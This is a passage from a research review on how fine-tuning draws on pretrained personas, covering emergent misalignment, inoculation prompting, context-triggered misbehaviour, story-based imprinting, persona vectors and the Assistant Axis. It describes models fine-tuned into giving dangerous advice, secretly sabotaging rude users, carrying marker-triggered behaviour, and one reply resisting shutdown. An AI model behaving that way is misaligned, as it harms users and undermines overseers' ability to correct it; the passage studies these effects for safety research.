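The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the persona. Most of it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers to the same prompts. In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without reflections never did. A base model can therefore have a trait that becomes visible only after a certain kind of post-training. Likewise,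 an assistant that shows no sign of a human habit may still have learned it.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot give a model values it did not learn in pretraining. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one kind of fairly brief fine-tuning on small models.

### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning experiments changed much less text and had much broader effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

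According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the effect depended both on the code being insecure and on the user not having asked for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give such a response. A malicious programmer is more likely than a well-meaning one to supply insecure code unasked, so each training example raises the odds that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would supply it about equally often, and the odds would hardly change. (The next section covers the patterns inside the network that accompany this shift.)

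The same thing can happen without any bad behaviour. In another experiment, which Marks and colleagues discuss, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for most of the 1880s. Someone who uses those bird names probably lived in the nineteenth century, and the model's answer on an unrelated subject fits such a person. If a few old words can change what a model presents as fact, fine-tuning for a chatty style might also bring in other habits of chatty people, depending on how often the style and those habits appear together in the pretraining text.

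A result in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) is harder to explain. GPT-4.1 became somewhat misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after fine-tuning on popular tastes. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats the strange answers as signs of malign intent. The result fits the persona theory if people who give such answers online are often trolling, but probably nobody would have predicted it from the theory.

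### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If a request for insecure code stops the model from inferring malice, developers can use this effect deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

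Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model began to answer other questions that way too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

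The method also works on emergent misalignment. When the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code, but the bad behaviour almost never spread to other tasks. A very similar instruction that only mentioned writing code had no effect, so the instruction has to describe the bad behaviour.

Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction to reply in Spanish makes Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to correct. In a hypothetical case where the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish reply from 0.001 to 0.95, the penalty falls from −ln 0.001, or 6.9, to −ln 0.95, or 0.05. Training then does little to make the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general. This explanation and the one about inferred character usually predict the same results, since a request that makes a behaviour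 expected also makes it poor evidence about the Assistant's character.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the instructions that most strongly produced a behaviour before fine-tuning were generally the best at preventing the model from learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The fifth was a base model trained on programs written to pass only the visible test. None of the instructions made it cheat before fine-tuning, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but they still reduced cheating afterwards. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did much more to stop a model from learning to flatter users than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

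In one of these experiments, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Training with four of the five instructions they tried, such as a request for a "very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less abusive than training without them, even when the model trained without them received a safety instruction at the time of use. The replies were also slightly more persuasive. Training can therefore separate the tone of forum text from the skill of its arguments, even when both appear in the same sentences.

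### Behaviour that returns in familiar contexts

Inoculation may tie a behaviour to particular contexts more than it removes the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: inoculation, mixing bad examples with ordinary ones, and adding ordinary training afterwards. All three gave good results on standard questions, but the bad behaviour came back when a question resembled the training examples.

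In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip". In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to answer in a template that looked like Python code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not remove this kind of effect.

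After inoculation prompting, instructions that merely resembled the training instruction could bring the behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had found the same effect with the instruction "You write secure code". Less misalignment remained when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues interpret this as the model learning different personas for different contexts. A small set of training examples could thus make a model inconsistent without developers or users noticing, because the inconsistency appears only with certain topics or formats.

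Earlier training can also determine how a model interprets an inoculating instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a special marker and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents stating that AI systems misbehave only when the marker is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the marker in the instructions. When tested without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same instructions but not midtrained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41% respectively. The instructions alone had not helped, so the documents must have changed what the model learned from the same bad examples.

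The method did not work reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and similar contexts could still trigger the behaviour. An ordinary inoculating instruction worked at least as well overall. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about how training stages interact than as a practical remedy.

### Stories about human characters

In most of these fine-tuning experiments, the Assistant itself behaves in the unwanted way. *Story Imprinting* (2026) instead fine-tuned models on synthetic stories of about 500 to 1,000 words in which only human characters behave that way. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant writes it.

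The first experiment used 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for help with a task such as planning a trip. In 100 of them, the person asking starts insulting the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. In the other 5,900, both people remain polite and the advice is good. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these stories, then had another model play a user who brought it everyday problems that the stories had not covered.

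The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of chats where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. With rude users, a version fine-tuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1. In one chat about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the Assistant gave sensible safety advice until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

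Kimi-K2.6, an openly available model, showed a similar pattern, but it sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without the sabotage stories. It seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and changed the advice to please the user. The researchers worried that a similar effect might inflate the results for GPT-4.1, so they repeated the test with fixed user messages and found much the same pattern.

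In the second experiment, the trait appeared only in the narration. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but in some stories their body language suggested that they disliked the work. One helper's fingers stopped mid-keystroke when a colleague mentioned a range of cells. The researchers removed any story whose narration stated the preference, then asked the fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional-support tasks, and between logic puzzles and comforting films and books. The puzzles, films and books did not appear in the stories. The table gives the probability that the model chose the more analytical option.

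| Stories used in fine-tuning | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference implied | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No character in the training text had refused a spreadsheet task or stated a preference, so the model could not have copied the choice word for word. The apparent liking for spreadsheets extended to logic puzzles, but the apparent dislike hardly did.

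### Which characters affect the Assistant

The researchers next tested which characters had the most influence on the Assistant. They combined 4,000 stories about one kind of character with 4,000 about another and gave each kind a different quirk. When told not to do something, a helpful character might start talking about bees and a dismissive one about crows. Because these quirks are so odd, the researchers could tell which characters the Assistant had picked them up from. They also repeated each experiment with the quirks swapped, in case bees were easier to learn than crows.

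The Assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of chats and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The Assistant adopts more from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the *affinity effect*. The gap was smaller, about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was as polite as the helpful one but asked for help instead of giving it.

When told to be dismissive, the model instead favoured the dismissive character's quirk. It had therefore learned both quirks and associated each with a kind of person. The effect also appeared in a base model fine-tuned on the stories, so it doesn't depend on an assistant's usual post-training.

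The affinity effect can also reveal less obvious aspects of how a model represents the Assistant. In another set of stories, objects such as branded cups and sweatshirts linked the helper to a university. The researchers left the university's name blank when writing the stories and filled it in afterwards, so the characters did not differ in any other way on average. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirks of characters from elite universities such as Yale and MIT in 49.6% of chats, compared with 21.7% for characters from less prestigious ones such as the University of Northern Iowa.

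Beliefs transferred as well. In these stories, one character argued for giving priority to either future generations or people alive today. When the elite characters favoured future generations, 54.8% of GPT-4.1's answers to open questions did too. That share was 27.5% when university and opinion were unrelated, and 21.1% when the elite characters favoured people alive today. Results were less clear in a second test, where the model chose between charities. Even stories with no link between university and opinion raised the choice of future-focused charities from 16.3% to 69.2%, so fine-tuning on the debates had a large effect of its own.

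Developers presumably never trained GPT-4.1 to present itself as a Yale graduate. The researchers suggest that it may represent the Assistant as similar to Yale graduates because both seem expert in many subjects, or because simulating a highly educated person improved its answers during post-training. The model might instead give more weight to prestigious sources, although the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility made little difference.

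### A possible conflict with the persona selection model

The researchers think these findings may conflict with the persona selection model, which holds that fine-tuning works by providing evidence about who the Assistant is. A third-person story about two people gives no direct evidence about the Assistant. Also, pretraining text is unlikely to contain helpful people who talk about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have selected a persona that already had this habit.

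In the strict version of the persona theory, fine-tuning changes only the weights $w_a$ in the mixture formula from the theory section. These weights represent how likely each kind of character is to be the one writing. But the stories seem to change $p_a$, which represents how a given kind of character behaves. The model learns that helpful people mention bees, so the Assistant, as a helpful character, mentions them too.

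The researchers offer an explanation in terms of the network's internal state. Let $L_T$ be that state just after a trigger $T$, such as an insult, and let $B$ be the behaviour that follows. Training teaches the network that

$$L_T(\text{story}) \to B$$

and the same behaviour follows in a chat to the extent that $L_T(\text{chat})$ resembles $L_T(\text{story})$. A polite, knowledgeable helper in a story produces a state more like the Assistant's than a dismissive one does. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater influence than stories about people, so sharing the Assistant's manner may matter more than being an AI.

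The results are a serious problem for the strict version of the theory, which Marks and colleagues already considered too strong. The weaker version accommodates them more easily, since it allows later training to teach the Assistant new things. The affinity effect supports one part of that version, because human characters could hardly influence the Assistant like this if the network represented the two quite separately. But a developer could not have used the theory to predict that a story about two colleagues could teach an assistant to sabotage rude users.

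It is less clear how much the fiction in an ordinary pretraining collection affects an assistant. The synthetic stories repeat one pattern hundreds or thousands of times, whereas in human writing some helpful people respond badly to insults, others respond well, and most text is about something else. Simple triggered quirks persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But the rival quirks transferred much more weakly in the base model when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining text.

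Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which documents in real pretraining text had most influenced particular outputs. Their method estimates how an output would change if a document had a different weight in training, without retraining the model. For a reply in which the Assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

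## Evidence from inside the network

Experiments on behaviour can test the persona theory only indirectly, because the theory is about what a network represents. Researchers can also measure the activity inside a network and change it while the model writes.

### Finding the direction for a trait

At each layer of a network, the activity for one token is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the *direction* in this space that corresponds to a trait, they use the method that Karvonen used for chess skill, but with answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite in place of strong and weak games:

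$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

To test the direction, they steer the model by adding a multiple of it to the activity *h*:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v$$

If *v* really controls the trait, a positive *c* should strengthen it and a negative *c* should weaken it.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises research by Chen and colleagues, who automated the procedure. Given a trait and a short description of it, their software writes the contrasting prompts and computes the direction, which they call a *persona vector*. They tested it on two small assistants, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

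These vectors also track changes caused by training. The models showed all three traits after fine-tuning on wrong answers to maths problems. The researchers could largely prevent such changes by adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards. Anthropic's explanation is much like the one Tan and colleagues gave for inoculation prompting, except that the trait comes from the added vector instead of an instruction.

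Finding a trait vector in a finished assistant does not show when the network learned the trait, since post-training could have created the vector. As one sign of an earlier origin, Marks and colleagues mention that the vector for "evil" breaks down into narrower components, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which are also active when the model processes pretraining text containing that behaviour.

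### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the cause of a behaviour without naming a trait in advance. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent each pattern of activity as a combination of a few *features* from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed a sample of its pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features.

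Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice had made it misaligned in general. Researchers compared the model before and after this fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that affected misaligned behaviour most.

The most powerful of these was the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a feature the model already used to write such characters' lines, as the persona theory predicts.

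Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm, and one was most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice, and these models also gave more absurd answers. Some of the bad advice may therefore come from a joker persona rather than a malicious one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one of them made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then searched a million web pages from the Olmo 3 collection for text that activates such features. They used this collection because the developers of the four models have not published their training text. The pages that activated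 the features most strongly were mainly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, along with fan pages about fictional characters. Villains and domination were recurring themes.

However, the researchers did not reproduce the behaviour when they fine-tuned three of the models on these pages, each preceded by a suitable user request. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% and the answers stayed mostly coherent. The same procedure with random pages gave 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant, and that model-written answers do this efficiently. Their search shows what kind of text activates the features, but not that this text created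 them.

They also found that the features that most effectively caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from already misaligned models. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour without being the reason a particular model shows it. Subtracting the direction is a more informative test, and the toxic persona feature passed this test.

### The Assistant among other roles

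In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the Assistant lies among other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, generating 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the models' internal activity for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most.

The most important direction was very similar in all three models. It had characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant was near the consultants' end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine most important directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The researchers define the *Assistant Axis* as the Assistant's average activity minus the average for the other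 roles, which is close to the main direction.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, the end of the main direction nearest the Assistant had traits such as "conscientious" and "methodical", and the other end had traits such as "flippant" and "mercurial". This suggests that post-training moves a model away from some of the carelessness of human text. In Gemma, though, a separate direction ran from informal roles, such as bartenders and podcasters, to systematic ones, such as perfectionists, and the Assistant was not near either end. A model can apparently be fully in its Assistant role and still write rather casually.

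Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to fully take on another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer their base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, fewer speakers with a religious purpose, and more speakers who described themselves as friendly and kind. The Assistant end of the axis therefore mostly represents helpful people in a base model. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from these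 human personas and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

This shows that the direction already had a meaning in the base models, but not that it was important in them, because the researchers had found it in the post-trained versions. In a second test, they gave base Gemma the answers its post-trained version had written in the different roles, and analysed the base model's own activity as it processed them. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. The base model therefore already distinguished these roles in much the same way, at least in text that another model had written.

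### Conversations that move a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also measured the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They drifted furthest in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it.

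The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the next turn, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved. The drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual loss of character. This may differ from the problem Laban and Hayashi found, where models relied on their own early mistakes.

The further the model's first answer drifted from the Assistant, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Some distant roles were harmless, however. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon role led to much more harm.

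The researchers could reduce the harm by keeping the activity within its usual range on the axis. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value they allow, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis. At a position of 3 with a limit of 5, the rule adds 2 units of *v*, while at 6 it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

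### Directions that form early in pretraining

If post-training reuses directions from pretraining, researchers should be able to find them in unfinished base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OLMo-3-7B and 15 of Apertus-8B.

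Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character named Alex as either cruel or kind, then had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. They computed each vector from continuations that were coherent and clearly showed the intended trait.

In OLMo, usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model writes coherently. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect almost immediately, while the vector for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

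The researchers also compared three kinds of text for finding and testing the vector for evil in the fully pretrained base model. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 (no evil) to 100. The first row of the table gives the average score without steering, and the other rows show how much steering added to that score.

| Text used to find the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on stories |
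|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All the increases are statistically significant except the 3.7. The increases are modest on average but vary widely, so steering probably changed some continuations drastically and many hardly at all. The effect was still specific to the trait, since the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as random directions of the same size across all four traits.

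Vectors from early OLMo checkpoints also steered the finished assistant. Fine-tuning on worked examples weakened only the rudeness vector's effect, probably because the examples were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it shows.

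Steering an assistant with an early vector does not show that the assistant itself uses that exact direction, because many partly different directions can evidently produce the same trait. The earliest vectors had a *cosine similarity* of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The three vectors for evil in the table had similarities below 0.5 with one another. In Apertus, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, vectors for evil from before the 13-trillion-token point had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The vectors for rudeness and sycophancy transferred better.

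Base models represent emotion too. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. In base and post-trained versions of three models, a linear probe separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones. Identifying the specific emotion was slightly harder without emotional words, especially for the smallest model. A model can therefore recognise emotion in a text without post-training. This test does not show whether an assistant uses the same representations when it writes an emotional reply.

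### Reused features and new ones

All this is good evidence that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built. Some of an assistant's behaviour may still come from post-training, which can add new features to the network and combine the old ones differently.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changed how models represented a text less than it changed how they used that information when answering. A post-trained model could therefore have the same knowledge of human writing as its base model but behave quite differently. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) cites earlier findings that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing while base models cannot, so at least this ability seems to depend on post-training.

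Researchers can look for new features directly with a *crosscoder*, which learns a single dictionary for the activity of two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder labelled many features as new when the base model had them too, but an improved version still found features specific to the chat model. One was active when a user stated something false, another when a user asked about the model's own feelings, and several were involved in refusing requests. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's.

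These may be things the model learned in post-training, but Minder and colleagues could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had become active in different places. Over whole responses, the activity that the crosscoder failed to describe also explained at least as much of the difference between the two models as the features it found.

The kind of post-training probably also matters. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared post-trained models with their original versions and found that fine-tuning on worked examples created many features specific to the new model and removed some of the original ones, while reinforcement learning changed far fewer. Some of the new features could be errors of the kind Minder and colleagues found, since this study also used crosscoders.

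More generally, Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will mostly find reused ones and overestimate how much of an assistant comes from pretraining. They call this a *streetlight effect*, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

The methods in this section may miss behaviour that first appears in post-training. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary from pretraining text, so a feature that appeared only in post-training would probably have no entry in it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only existing features that became stronger or weaker. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis start from traits and roles that people already name. Suppose reinforcement learning taught a model to add an extra section whenever a request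 contained a list, because such answers scored well. No human trait corresponds to that habit, so nobody would think to write the contrasting prompts needed to find it.

The researchers also chose traits that matter for safety, such as malice and flattery. Their results for rudeness and humour are relevant to informal register, but they did not look for directions that make an assistant grade the same essay differently each time or add unrequested work. Karvonen's skill direction is the closest match to careless work, and it came from a chess model with no post-training.

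## Comparisons of models with people

A network can represent human traits without behaving much like a person. Researchers measure the resemblance by giving people and models the same task, or by comparing what they write. The most informative studies also test the base model, because any difference between it and the assistant comes from post-training.

### Writing style

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style in the writing of 13 existing models and four small ones trained for the study. Each model wrote 1,000 texts on a range of topics. Mahapatra compared how often each feature appeared in these texts and in 100,000 documents from a pretraining collection. The table gives some of the averages for the 13 existing models. A value of 1 means the models use a feature as often as the documents do.

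| Feature | Frequency relative to the documents |
|---|---|
| Headers | 169 |
| "In conclusion" | 50 |
| "Delve into" | 37 |
| Bullet points | 31 |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 3.3 |
| Hedging | 0.83 |
| Formal tone | 0.80 |
| Dashes | 0.18 |
| Semicolons | 0.03 |

Most of the average for headers comes from OLMo-1B-Instruct, whose output contained them about 2,100 times as often as the documents. The average for the other twelve models is about 8 times. The figures also compare different kinds of writing. The models mostly wrote explanations, while the documents included all sorts of text, and people also use more headings and lists when explaining something than when writing a forum post. Mahapatra calls this *context shift* and considers it the main cause of the differences.

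Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see whether post-training contributed to the distinctive style. The average ratio across all 24 features rose in three pairs (from 8.1 to 104.6, from 4.0 to 10.9 and from 2.9 to 7.0) and fell in one (from 12.4 to 10.6). None of these changes was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not cause the style. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison of averages can easily miss a large effect when some features have ratios near zero and others have ratios in the hundreds.

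Some base models, however, already write like assistants. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the documents did. It dates from 2024, so it may have learned the phrase from text that earlier assistants wrote. Pythia-410M, which learned from a collection that predates ChatGPT, was the base model closest to its training text, with an average ratio of 1.13. It was also the smallest of the 13 models, so the age of its training data may not be the reason.

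In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) took real conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with assistants, removed something a person had written, and had models write a replacement. They tested seven base models and the post-trained versions of each. They compared the models' text with the human text using MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match in the range of content they cover. A score of 1 means that the collections are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower. The base models' replies were also more varied.

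In one conversation, the person had a list of preferences for a day out, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The person replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model wrote almost the same thing. The post-trained model wrote that it was in town for the day, requested recommendations and brought up outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models mentioned between 2.8 and 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Post-training seems to remove the small talk that people often make before they get to the point.

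The base models continued the dialogue, while the post-trained ones were told to simulate a user, and this difference in prompts may explain part of the gap. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception on another test, which compared the order in which speakers do things such as asking and informing. Its post-trained version was slightly closer to people than its base model.

Kang and colleagues explain their results with a mixture formula like the one in the theory section, and argue that post-training makes one kind of speaker likely in almost every context. This would explain why a base model can sound like a forum or a textbook, depending on the context, while an assistant sounds much the same in both. It also suggests that post-training removes most of the informality. But assistants' prose is not necessarily formal. Mahapatra found that markers of formal tone were slightly rarer in the models' writing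 than in the documents, so assistants' writing may stand out more for its structure and stock phrases than for formality.

### Human biases

Models can also reproduce human patterns of judgement. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but fewer would push someone off a footbridge to stop it. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models were likewise more likely to accept a sacrifice when it was less personal. These dilemmas are famous, though, so the models' training data probably contained many discussions of them, including what most people answer.

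*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) investigated the origin of cognitive biases in language models. The researchers scored each model on many biases and checked which models had similar scores. If biases come from pretraining, models built from the same base model should have similar scores even after different fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that pretraining was the main cause, and that random variation in training had only a small effect.

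Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison with people in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They scored each model with the same penalty as in pretraining, based on the probability it had given to what each participant did. In one experiment, participants had to decide whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A good predictor has to assign some probability to mistakes like this, as it does to "I should of".

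Post-trained models predicted the participants less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. By convention, an effect of 0.2 counts as small, so post-trained models still predict people nearly as well as base models do. But the gap has grown in newer models. It was 0.02 in Qwen 2, 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people.

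Binz and colleagues found that a model's most likely answer matches people's answers less often after post-training. Greater certainty about the same answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since it would leave less room for human variation but would not reduce these matches. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They also cite earlier studies in which human-like biases faded in models with more post-training.

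Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that weaker biases don't always mean better judgement. Well-known puzzles that test for bias usually appear online with their solutions. A model may therefore avoid the mistake on a well-known puzzle because the answer was in its training data, and still make the same kind of mistake on an unfamiliar problem.

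Post-training can also make a model behave more like people if it trains the model to do so. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments. On tasks it had not been trained on, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

### Choosing what to do

Most of these experiments tell participants what to achieve. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied what people and models choose when nobody sets them a goal. In the study's game, 175 people played apprentice alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. Nobody asked the players to learn all six recipes or paid them extra for doing so. A surprise test at the end covered every potion.

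People tended to explore a range of potions, learn the recipes gradually and practise the ones they knew. On average, they got 64% of the recipes right in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions successfully more often than people did during the game but did worse in the test, because they had mostly repeated recipes that already worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most human-like. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did, but its test score was nearly perfect, and its scores varied much less between runs than people's did between individuals.

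Molinaro and colleagues then told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as human participants and described the conditions of the original study, including that the participants were university students. This had little effect, and it made Gemini repeat itself less than people do. Even Centaur, which had successfully predicted responses in other experiments, did not choose goals as people did in this game.

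The format of the game may have encouraged repetition, because after each turn the researchers added the model's choice to the text it received for the next turn. If that text shows the same potion brewed successfully ten times, an eleventh attempt is a likely continuation. A person in the same position might get bored or curious. However, Molinaro and colleagues found that the differences remained when GPT-5.4 used the same on-screen game as the human players, so the text format cannot fully explain them.

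### Describing a person to a model

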